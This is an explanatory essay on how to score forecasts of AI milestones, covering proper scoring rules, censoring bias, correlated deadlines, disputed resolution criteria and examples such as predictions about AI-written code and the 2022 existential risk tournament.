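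Someone who is unsure of the rate should postpone their median date faster. Suppose they think the true median is equally likely to be two years or twenty. They start with a 16 per cent chance of the milestone arriving in the coming year. After four years without the milestone, the twenty-year median is about 3.5 times as likely as the two-year one, and the chance for the next year is down to 9 per cent.

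According to AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2027 for artificial general intelligence in January 2025 and of December 2030 a year later. His median moved back by about three and a half years in one year, so the passage of time cannot be the only reason it changed.

### Credit for being close

If a forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of year four, the Brier score is 0.56 whether it arrives a month late, a century late or never. That score is right for a claim about the deadline, but it is a poor measure of how well the forecaster judged the timing.

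The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole curve. For every possible deadline *s*, take the probability *F*(*s*), compare it with what had happened by then, and work out the Brier score. Then add up all those scores:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − *o*(*s*))² d*s*

Here *o*(*s*) is 0 for deadlines before the event and 1 from the event onwards. Metaculus rescales the range of possible dates to run from 0 to 1, so the result is the average Brier score over all the deadlines. Without rescaling, the CRPS is in units of time. A forecaster who is certain of one date gets a CRPS equal to the error, which is one month if the event happens a month before or after that date.

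For the curve with a median of two years, the two scores compare as follows:

| Milestone arrives after | Brier score for "by year four: 75%" | CRPS of the whole curve, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Just under 4 years | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| 4 years and 1 month | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| 10 years | 0.56 | 5.85 |

If the milestone arrives just after the deadline instead of just before it, the Brier score is nine times as high, while the CRPS hardly changes. The CRPS also differs between an arrival after two years and one just before the deadline, although both get the same Brier score.

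The log score can also grade a curve, but it uses only the height of the probability density on the day the event happens, so it gives no credit for probability placed on the day before. Metaculus grades its date questions this way. Each question also has a range of dates, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that if the event falls outside the range, the forecast is scored as an answer to the yes-or-no question of whether it would. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of Tetlock's project, often asks for probabilities on several date ranges. Its ordinary Brier score would ignore how close a wrong range was, so the site uses a separate rule that rewards near misses, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

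### Several deadlines for one milestone

Forecasters often give probabilities that the same milestone will be reached by 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030. This is useful because it shows how much their probability rises with each later deadline. But the date the milestone is reached decides all four claims, so a grader who counts them as four separate successes or failures exaggerates the evidence.

On the two-year curve, the outcomes for the first four year-ends have an average correlation of about 0.6. By the earlier formula for correlated questions, they carry about as much information as 1.4 independent claims. Adding more deadlines in between adds little information, because around year two the outcomes for deadlines a month apart have a correlation of 0.97.

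The same mistake can inflate a comparison between two people. Suppose Person A gives a milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of year one and 75 per cent by the end of year two, while Person B gives 20 and 36 per cent. If the milestone hasn't arrived after one year, the odds shift toward B by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If it still hasn't arrived after two, the factor for the whole two years is 0.64/0.25 = 2.56. Multiplying the two factors to get 4.1 would be wrong because the second already includes the first year.

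A grader can average the Brier scores for all the deadlines and count the result as one observation. Metaculus does something similar in its tournaments by giving less weight to highly correlated questions.

### Scoring before the deadline

A prediction that a milestone will arrive by a deadline can be confirmed on any day before then, but it can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives ten independent milestones a 50 per cent chance each of arriving by the end of the year. If the chance of arrival is constant through the year, about three will have arrived by the end of June. A grader who checks the record in July will find about three settled predictions, all of them correct, because the rest are still open.

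This makes a good forecaster look too timid and a reckless one look skilled. In July, a forecaster who gave all ten milestones 90 per cent has a Brier score of 0.01, while one who gave them all 50 per cent has a score of 0.25. By the end of the year, with five milestones reached and five missed, the first forecaster's score has worsened to 0.41 and the second's is still 0.25.

The bias can be extreme for distant deadlines. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, if a question about whether something will happen "before 2040" already has an answer in 2035, the answer must be yes.

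Even a few such questions can distort a large record. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, examined 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the share of events that happened at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

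The simplest remedy is to leave out every claim whose deadline hasn't passed, including those that have already come true. In the example, that would leave nothing to grade in July. Lehmann prefers to collect the forecaster's whole curve in advance, giving the chance that each milestone arrives by each date. If the curve had given each milestone a 29 per cent chance of arriving by the end of June, the grader could compare that with the three out of ten that had arrived and find the forecaster well calibrated.

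Medical statisticians face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) start from the principle of cutting off the forecast where observation stops and scoring what is left. For the CRPS, this means adding up the Brier scores only for deadlines up to today, so a grader can compare forecasts before the milestone arrives. If nothing has happened after one year, the curve with a two-year median has a penalty of 0.03 years, while a curve with a six-month median has a penalty of 0.26.

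Without the cut-off, scoring can favour a forecaster who expects events too early, as Taggart and colleagues showed in a simulation of 10,000 product failures and five forecasters. One forecaster used the available information correctly, while another had the same information but expected failures too early. After four months, about 21 per cent of the products had failed. Scored on those failures alone, the forecaster who expected them too early came first, with an average CRPS of 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). When all the products were scored with a cut-off at six months, the forecaster who used the information correctly won, with 0.232 against 0.275.

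A score that includes events that haven't happened yet can still be biased if it treats them differently from those that have. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a score, which it called proper, that uses the whole probability curve for events that have happened but only the part up to the end of observation for those that haven't. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation, this score again favoured the forecaster who expected failures too early, because it penalised probability placed on later dates only for events that had happened.

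The cut-off date must not depend on the outcome. A critic who waits until a milestone arrives and then immediately grades everyone's predictions brings the bias back.

### Records full of short deadlines

Leaving out claims with future deadlines creates a different problem, because most of the remaining claims have short deadlines. A forecasting site that opened two years ago can't yet grade any of its ten-year questions.

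Most milestones don't arrive within a short period. On the two-year curve, the chance of arrival within three months is about 8 per cent. A forecaster who always says zero has an expected Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.076 for one who knows the exact probability. The informed forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 177 independent questions. With two-year deadlines, the expected scores are 0.50 and 0.25, and the lead reaches two standard errors after 16 questions. A record full of short deadlines therefore makes people who expect nothing to happen look accurate, but it is weak evidence of whether they are right over a decade.

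Both biases appear in one early record of AI forecasts. Charles Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions that asked for a date. Seven had been settled, and in six of them the event came earlier than the median forecast. That suggests AI was moving faster than forecasters expected, but Dillon also checked the questions that were still open. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25 per cent chance of being settled by then. Their probabilities implied that about six or more of those 11 should have been settled, and only four were. (One of the open questions arguably should have been settled too, which would narrow the gap.)

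The yes-or-no questions, by contrast, suggested over-optimism from the start. There were 41 about whether a development would happen by a given date, all less than a year away, with a median of 77 days. The forecasts implied about 17 yeses, but there were 11. Dillon calculated that there was only about a 2.5 per cent chance of so few if the forecasts were right and the questions independent. AI questions aren't independent, so the evidence of over-optimism is weaker than that figure suggests. The questions also covered only a few months of progress each, and a forecaster who overestimates progress over that period could still underestimate how much will happen by 2035.

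### Which forecast counts

Many forecasters revise their probabilities as the deadline approaches, so a grader has to decide which ones to use. Suppose a question stays open for ten months and the event happens on the last day. One person says 30 per cent for eight months and 90 per cent for the last two. Their first forecast scores 0.49 and their last scores 0.01. A time-averaged score weights each forecast by how long it stood:

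0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.394

A second person who said 60 per cent throughout scores 0.16. The first person's final forecast was closer to the outcome, but the second person's forecast would have been more useful to anyone who had to make plans in the first eight months.

Good Judgment Open averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores, carrying each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it. It leaves out the days before the first forecast. Metaculus gives those days a score of zero, which on its main scale is also the score for a forecast of 50 per cent. A grader can also score a single snapshot, as Dillon did with the forecasts that stood a quarter of the way through each question's duration, before the answer became obvious.

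Time-averaging goes wrong if an early "yes" shortens the average. Take a two-year question on the two-year curve, and suppose for simplicity that the milestone can arrive only at the end of a year. The honest forecast in the first year is 50 per cent. If the milestone arrives at the end of that year, the question closes and the first year's forecast makes up the whole score. Otherwise it makes up half. An early "yes" therefore counts double, and the first-year forecast with the best expected score is

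(0.293 + 0.207/2) / (0.293 + 0.207/2 + 0.5/2) = 0.61

So the forecaster expects a better score from entering 61 per cent than from entering the probability they believe. Sempere and Lawsen prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) that Good Judgment Open's rule isn't proper, and that forecasters can sometimes gain by entering a probability much higher than their own.

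Metaculus averages scores over the full scheduled period, even when a question resolves early, and gives every day after an early "yes" a score of zero. Without those zeros, a forecaster on its example question, whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, could gain by starting near 100 per cent and lowering the forecast later, since only a "yes" can come early. With them, each day has a fixed weight, as if it were a separate question. This can annoy people who were right early and get a small score.

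An impatient forecaster may misreport probabilities even under a proper scoring rule. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that people who value earlier rewards more have a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event. If our forecaster values a reward after one year twice as much as one after two, the best first-year forecast is again 61 per cent.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect by comparing two kinds of Metaculus question. Some asked about events with a fixed date, such as elections, while others asked about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They left out questions whose deadlines hadn't passed. When forecasters said 25 per cent, the fixed-date events happened 23.2 per cent of the time and the others 17.1 per cent. The gap remained when they compared forecasts by the same people and balanced the topics.

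The cause may be that people expect too much change, not that they are impatient. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a few questions asking whether something would *not* happen, which they think a cognitive bias is unlikely to produce. But someone who overestimates the chance of change will also underestimate the chance of no change. The forecasts were also mostly short-term, with a median of 118 days, and only about 3 per cent of those on events that could happen at any time were about AI. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow with longer deadlines, but they can't confirm this with their data.

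Their preferred remedy is to ask whether the event will have happened by each of several fixed dates, and to wait until each date before giving any reward. The answers form an approximate curve. This can work on a forecasting site, but a pundit whose milestone arrives early gets credit straight away, while a sceptic has to wait for the deadline.

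## Deciding whether a milestone was reached

All the scores so far depend on knowing whether the milestone was reached by the deadline and, if so, on what day. With AI milestones, someone usually has to decide this using resolution criteria written a year or more earlier, and the field has changed since. Companies drop risk categories, researchers rewrite their tests, and two organisations can test the same model and get different results.

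The survey that asked about OpenAI's risk ratings for 2025 ran into several of these problems within one year. It also asked how well AI systems would score on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and how much revenue three AI companies would have.

### When the measure changes

The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high, but OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. Its later models might have deserved the old "high" rating, but OpenAI no longer issued one, so the question had no answer.

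One more sentence in the criteria would have prevented this, such as a rule that the last published rating stands if OpenAI stops issuing ratings. That rule takes no effort to apply, but the answer would then be no even if OpenAI released a dangerously persuasive model in May. Alternatively, the criteria could have named an outside expert to apply the old definition to new models. That would stay closer to the original question, but the expert would need access to the models and would have to make judgements that OpenAI used to make.

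A benchmark can also keep its name while its contents change. OSWorld is a set of 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its maintainers update it continuously, which is unusual for a benchmark. According to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and about 10 per cent of tasks rely on live data from the web. The best score rose from 24.5 per cent when the survey opened to 72.6 per cent at the end of the year. Some of that rise may come from the new tasks, but measuring how much requires running the old models on them. Criteria can specify a fixed version of the benchmark, though any faulty tasks in that version then stay in.

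Epoch AI also revised the final OSWorld figure from 66.3 per cent to 72.6 after publishing its review. The median forecast was 60, so the revision doubled its error from 6.3 points to 12.6. A prediction that the best score would pass 70 per cent would have changed from false to true. Criteria should therefore specify the day on which the judge reads the source and whether later changes count.

The final score on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. "The best score by 31 December" meant the best score that somebody had measured, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have done better if anyone had tested them.

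### When the starting figure is wrong

FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The survey's starting score was 24 per cent, which OpenAI measured for its own o3 model. The final score of 40.7 per cent came from Epoch AI, whose tests often give somewhat lower results. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was about 18.7 per cent. The best score rose by about 17 points if you mix the two sources, and by 22 if you use Epoch AI's tests throughout.

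The median forecast, 40 per cent, was very close to the result, but forecasters who started from OpenAI's figure may have been predicting what OpenAI would measure. If OpenAI's results had stayed higher by the same ratio, the year's best score would have been about 52 per cent in OpenAI's tests, and the forecast would have been 12 points too low. Nobody knows whether the ratio would have held, so it is hard to say how much of the forecasters' success was luck.

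A starting figure can also be out of date. The survey put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of the total for December is about $6.4 billion. A year later, the total was $30.4 billion. A prediction that revenue would grow at least fivefold would therefore be true measured from the survey's figure (6.5 times) but false measured from Epoch AI's (4.8 times).

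The stale figure probably made the forecasts less accurate as well. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure forecasters saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which is about 40 per cent closer to the outcome. Epoch AI doubts that this explains the whole error, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

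Question writers can easily fix this by printing the date and source of the starting figure beside it and using the same source at the end. Correcting a figure partway through a survey can also cause problems. The organisers raised the starting score for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, several weeks after the survey opened, and some forecasters seem to have reasoned from the old score.

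### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Survey questions at least have criteria. Public predictions often have none, and a well-known one about programming shows how much this leaves open.

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered a question about AI and jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that programming was not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that "we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure.

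The 90 per cent claim has a number and a deadline, 10 September 2025. But "the code" could mean Anthropic's, the software industry's or the whole world's, and Amodei didn't say whether throwaway scripts count. He also didn't give a probability. The "70 or 80 percent" confidence he mentioned in the same conversation was about models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners arriving within two to four years.

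Three days later Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90 per cent "of all the code produced", which made it a claim about everyone's code. A photo caption also changed the "may" in the twelve-month forecast to "will".

Amodei later interpreted the claim much more narrowly. In September 2025 he said that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

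*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the claim a little over seven months after Amodei made it. The post charitably assumes that he meant Anthropic, and counts the lines that engineers merged into shared code bases. It estimates that AI wrote about half of these lines, with a minority of teams near 90 per cent. If every useful script counts, including those used once and thrown away, the share was probably closer to 90 per cent than 50. The post concludes that the prediction was probably false, and that it looks substantially worse if Amodei meant all professional programmers. The estimate is based on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic hadn't yet published a precise figure. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists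 the prediction as missed.

The share kept rising after the deadline, though the reported figures differ. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower official figure, saying that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines merged in May 2026. According to a footnote, leaders' estimates of 90 per cent or more include scripts and experimental code. The footnote also describes the 80 per cent figure as conservative, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote and other software generated some of the rest.

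Anthropic's stock-market prospectus finally put Claude's share of "code contributions" above 90 per cent, for September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If contributions are roughly the same as merged lines, Anthropic probably passed 90 per cent between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, rather than the three to six he predicted. Even on a reading that favours him, he got the date wrong, though he was right about the direction.

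Redwood Research also estimates how much the miss should count against Amodei. It reads "three to six months" as implying a median of about four and a half months, and therefore roughly a 65 per cent chance of success by month six. (The constant-chance curve from earlier would give 60.) The post's author guesses that they would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, so the miss slightly more than doubles the odds in the author's favour. To get that result, the author must have given the miss a probability of just over 70 per cent, against Amodei's 35. This is a reasonable way to gauge the size of the error, but it can't count as a score, because the author worked out both probabilities after the deadline.

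### One question, two records

Written criteria don't guarantee a verdict either. The survey's organisers settled the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as yes, while Metaculus's copy of it was still open more than six months after the deadline.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model could earn a "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by helping someone with only basic training in a relevant field create any threat of this kind, novel or not. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to come up with anything truly novel. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks they were right, but helping a beginner was enough to earn the rating.

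There was doubt because OpenAI had revised the framework, and a "high" rating under the new rules might not count for a question about the old ones. According to Epoch AI's review, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard, which supports the survey's answer of yes.

Someone who entered 30 per cent in both the survey and Metaculus got a Brier score of 0.49 in the survey. The Metaculus question hasn't resolved yet, but if it resolves to no, the same forecast will score 0.09. That gap of 0.40 is larger than the 0.25 difference between a perfect forecast and always saying 50 per cent.

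An unresolved question matters more when money depends on the answer. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events. The contract required a permanent peace deal, but there was only an interim agreement, and in mid-June 2026 traders were still arguing over whether it qualified. Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, so people with money in a contract may help to decide its outcome. This contract was not about AI, but words such as "autonomously" or "human-level" could easily cause similar disputes over AI milestones.

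### Numbers, sources and judges

A numeric threshold and a named source would have settled most of the argument about code. For example, Amodei could have predicted that Claude would write at least 90 per cent of the lines merged at Anthropic in September 2025, according to a figure Anthropic would publish.

When a milestone is defined by a threshold, a small difference in measurement can decide whether it was reached. A FrontierMath score of 40.7 per cent passes a threshold of 40 by less than a point, yet OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures for o3 were more than five points apart. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting the score itself, as a probability curve over all possible values. The CRPS then changes only slightly if the final figure moves by a point.

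Naming the source in advance stops anyone from choosing the most flattering figure afterwards. But the source may stop publishing the relevant results, as OpenAI did for persuasion, or have an interest in the answer. Anthropic makes and sells Claude and also counts the code Claude writes, and outsiders can't easily check the count. Redwood Research trusts precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, more than remarks in interviews, because there are more safeguards against false statements in system cards. But waiting for a precise official figure can delay scoring, and the one for Anthropic's code appeared only well after the deadline.

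When a milestone is hard to reduce to a number, the criteria can name a judge. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts in the field gave it 9 per cent.

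Those forecasts are partly about AI and partly about Bostrom. Let *m* be the probability that the milestone is reached, *a* the chance that the judge says yes if it has been, and *b* the chance that the judge says yes if it hasn't. The probability of a yes is then

*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 1 per cent chance by 2030, thinks Bostrom would recognise it nine times in ten, and sees a 1 per cent chance that he would announce it wrongly if it had not arrived. The forecaster should then put the chance of an announcement at about 1.9 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the possible false announcement. For someone who gives AGI a 9 per cent chance, the two kinds of error almost cancel out, and the answer is still about 9 per cent. A question that relies on a named judge is therefore a poor way to measure very small probabilities.

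A judge may also die, change their mind or decline to answer. Bostrom might use a definition of AGI that many forecasters reject, and they would then have to predict his definition as well as the technology. Still, unlike a fixed threshold, a judge can take account of developments that nobody foresaw in 2022.

### A panel's opinion as the outcome

Having a panel judge whether a milestone was reached avoids relying on one person's health or definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. For one question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predict what percentage of the panel will then say each one best matches what happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent.

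The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented a predicted share of panellists' votes as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who thinks 30 per cent of panellists will choose a scenario should answer 30, whether they are 51 or 99 per cent sure of that share.

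The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, found that the report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked about the share, described the most common choice in a footnote, and reported the result as the chance of rapid progress.

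The answers can differ a lot. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" 90 per cent of the time if progress is rapid, and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. The formula above then gives a 36 per cent chance that the panel will choose "rapid".

For the share, suppose the same person expects 85 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20 per cent otherwise. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two, weighted by their chances, which is 35 per cent. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20 per cent, the more likely of the two results.

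More worryingly, the same answer can reflect very different beliefs about progress. If an expert with this view of the panel answered 23 per cent, their probability of rapid progress would be (23 − 20)/(85 − 20), or less than 5 per cent. If an expert who expected the panel to be unanimous and correct gave the same answer, their probability would be 23 per cent. The published average doesn't show which view of the panel respondents held. Some of them probably answered a different question anyway, since the text was three and a half pages long and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it.

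The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the question makes even a stubborn expert predict what their peers will say. He also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the error doesn't undermine the rest of the report, which covers 18 questions, but argues that this question was one of the few about AI progress in general.

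titotal's remedy is to ask for the probability of rapid progress directly, and to add a question about the panel that can be scored. The direct answer would show what experts believe, and the other would show how well they predict. This makes a long survey longer, but it seems worth it for a number that people will quote on its own.

Bouchard has another complaint that a direct question wouldn't resolve. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panellist in 2030 who has seen less progress than that will still have to choose "slow" as the best match, so a vote for "slow" won't show that the slow scenario came true.

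### When the criteria miss the point

More precise criteria make it easier to decide whether a milestone was reached, but they may not measure what people wanted to know. For example, if an engineer writes 100 lines by hand and has an AI system add 900 lines of rarely used tools, AI has written 90 per cent of the code even though the engineer has done as much typing as before.

A high AI share of merged code doesn't imply that people wrote only a small amount. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times the engineer's total daily amount in 2024. Engineers probably didn't type all of that 20 per cent, since it includes code from other software and lines that Anthropic couldn't trace to Claude.

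The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90 per cent of their code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate is somewhat too high.

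The FrontierMath criteria have a similar loophole. A model gets full marks for a correct final answer, and Epoch AI notes that models can sometimes guess that answer from an informal argument. A high score could therefore overstate how well AI does mathematics.

Conversely, an AI system may do what the forecaster had in mind without meeting the criteria. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023. The increase is good evidence against Hinton's advice about training, but his forecast was about performance, and AI could have become better than radiologists at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring them. The site reports that two language models, checking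 blind, agreed with its verdict. This suggests that the site applied its criteria correctly, but finding out whether AI outperformed radiologists would require a different test.

Criteria based on what companies report are also weak because a company may keep quiet about a dangerous ability. Several forecasters expected AI companies to hold back high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, to avoid scrutiny. The companies were more forthcoming than that, but forecasters can't rely on companies to disclose such results.

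Tetlock's cluster of small questions is the best protection against both kinds of mismatch. Anthropic's own statistics for late summer 2026 would be a good starting point for such a cluster. In September, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributions. In August, it "led" only 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* that "led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude also "collaborated" on about 90 per cent of that work, doing large chunks under close human direction. A grader with only one of these figures would get a very different idea of how far Anthropic had automated its work, depending on which figure it was.

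### Leaving out the unclear cases

If nobody can agree on an answer, the judge can declare the question unresolvable and leave it out of the record. This spares forecasters an arbitrary verdict. It can also change who looks skilled, as the persuasion question shows. A literal-minded judge could have answered no, because OpenAI never raised the rating to high. Here is how the median forecasts on OpenAI's four risk ratings would have scored under each decision:

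| Persuasion question | Average Brier score of the medians | Compared with always saying 50% (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.258 | Slightly worse |
| Counted as no | 0.233 | Better |
| Counted as yes | 0.283 | Worse |

Leaving questions out of a larger record distorts it if which ones are left out depends on what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 milestones a 30 per cent chance each, and 30 of them arrive. Ten of those arrive in a form that the question writers didn't foresee, and the judge drops them after a long argument. The 70 that don't arrive cause no argument, so they stay in. The record then shows that 20 of 90 milestones arrived, or 22 per cent, and a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too high.

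The bias can also run the other way. If all 30 successes are obvious but 14 near misses are so close that the judge drops them, the recorded success rate is 30 out of 86, or 35 per cent. The same forecaster now seems to have expected too few successes.

Forecasters who expect this have a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. In the case with ten dropped successes, the forecast with the best expected score is 22 per cent, which is the chance that a milestone arrives given that the judge counts the question. That is seven or eight points below the chance the forecaster actually gives the milestone, so it would mislead readers who want to know what the forecaster believes.

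Metaculus also annuls questions, so the problem isn't limited to small surveys. A judge who doesn't know the forecasts can't drop questions to favour a particular forecaster, but may still drop successes more often than failures. The grader can check for this by rescoring the record twice, first counting every excluded question as yes and then counting every one as no. For the four OpenAI ratings, the scores range from 0.233 to 0.283, which includes the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would score.

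## Expert panels and surveys with fixed questions

The organisers of expert panels and surveys ask everyone the same fixed questions, collect the answers and wait for the outcomes. When two groups have forecast the same benchmark score in the same month, a grader can compare them without first working out how hard the question was. A debatable verdict or a badly chosen baseline will affect both groups.

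### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, chosen for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

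Four of those questions concerned well-known tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems for school pupils, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth test was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than either group expected, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened:

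| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

On the gold medal, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84. The experts' lead looks narrow because both scores are close to the worst possible. The log score separates the groups more clearly because the gap depends on the ratio of their probabilities, shown in the last column. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

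The four outcomes were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If they had been independent, a grader could multiply the four ratios, and the odds would shift toward the experts by a factor of about 65. At the other extreme, if the three likelier outcomes always accompanied a gold medal, each group's probability for all four together would equal its probability for the gold, and the factor would be only 3.7. The true figure is somewhere between the two. This is decent evidence that the experts had the better view of AI progress from 2022 to 2025, but it comes from a single period of rapid progress.

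Expecting fast technical change would have improved a forecaster's score on AI but worsened it on climate technology, where the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters and were less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

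Across all the answered questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to the 3rd percentile.

### Losing to "no change"

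Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Unlikely events are awkward to score with the Brier score because a small error can leave a forecaster worse off than someone who always says zero. If an event has a true chance of *q*, someone who always says zero has an expected score of *q*. Someone who says *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lower, and so better, only if *p* is less than 2*q*. So if the true chance is 3 per cent, a forecaster who says 7 per cent will do worse on average than one who always says zero. A four-point error is small by most standards, and would hardly matter on a question about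 a coming election.

A forecast of "no change" would have done very badly on the four AI tests. It scored well overall because of the other questions, so its score is weak evidence of how hard AI progress is to predict.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat one that extended the existing trend.

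For the mean, the gain from combining forecasts follows from an identity. If several people give an event probabilities *p*ᵢ with mean *m*, then

average of (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + variance of the *p*ᵢ

If three people give an event probabilities of 10, 40 and 70 per cent and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. Their mean forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.36. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts. Because variance is never negative, the mean forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores, and its advantage grows as the forecasts spread out.

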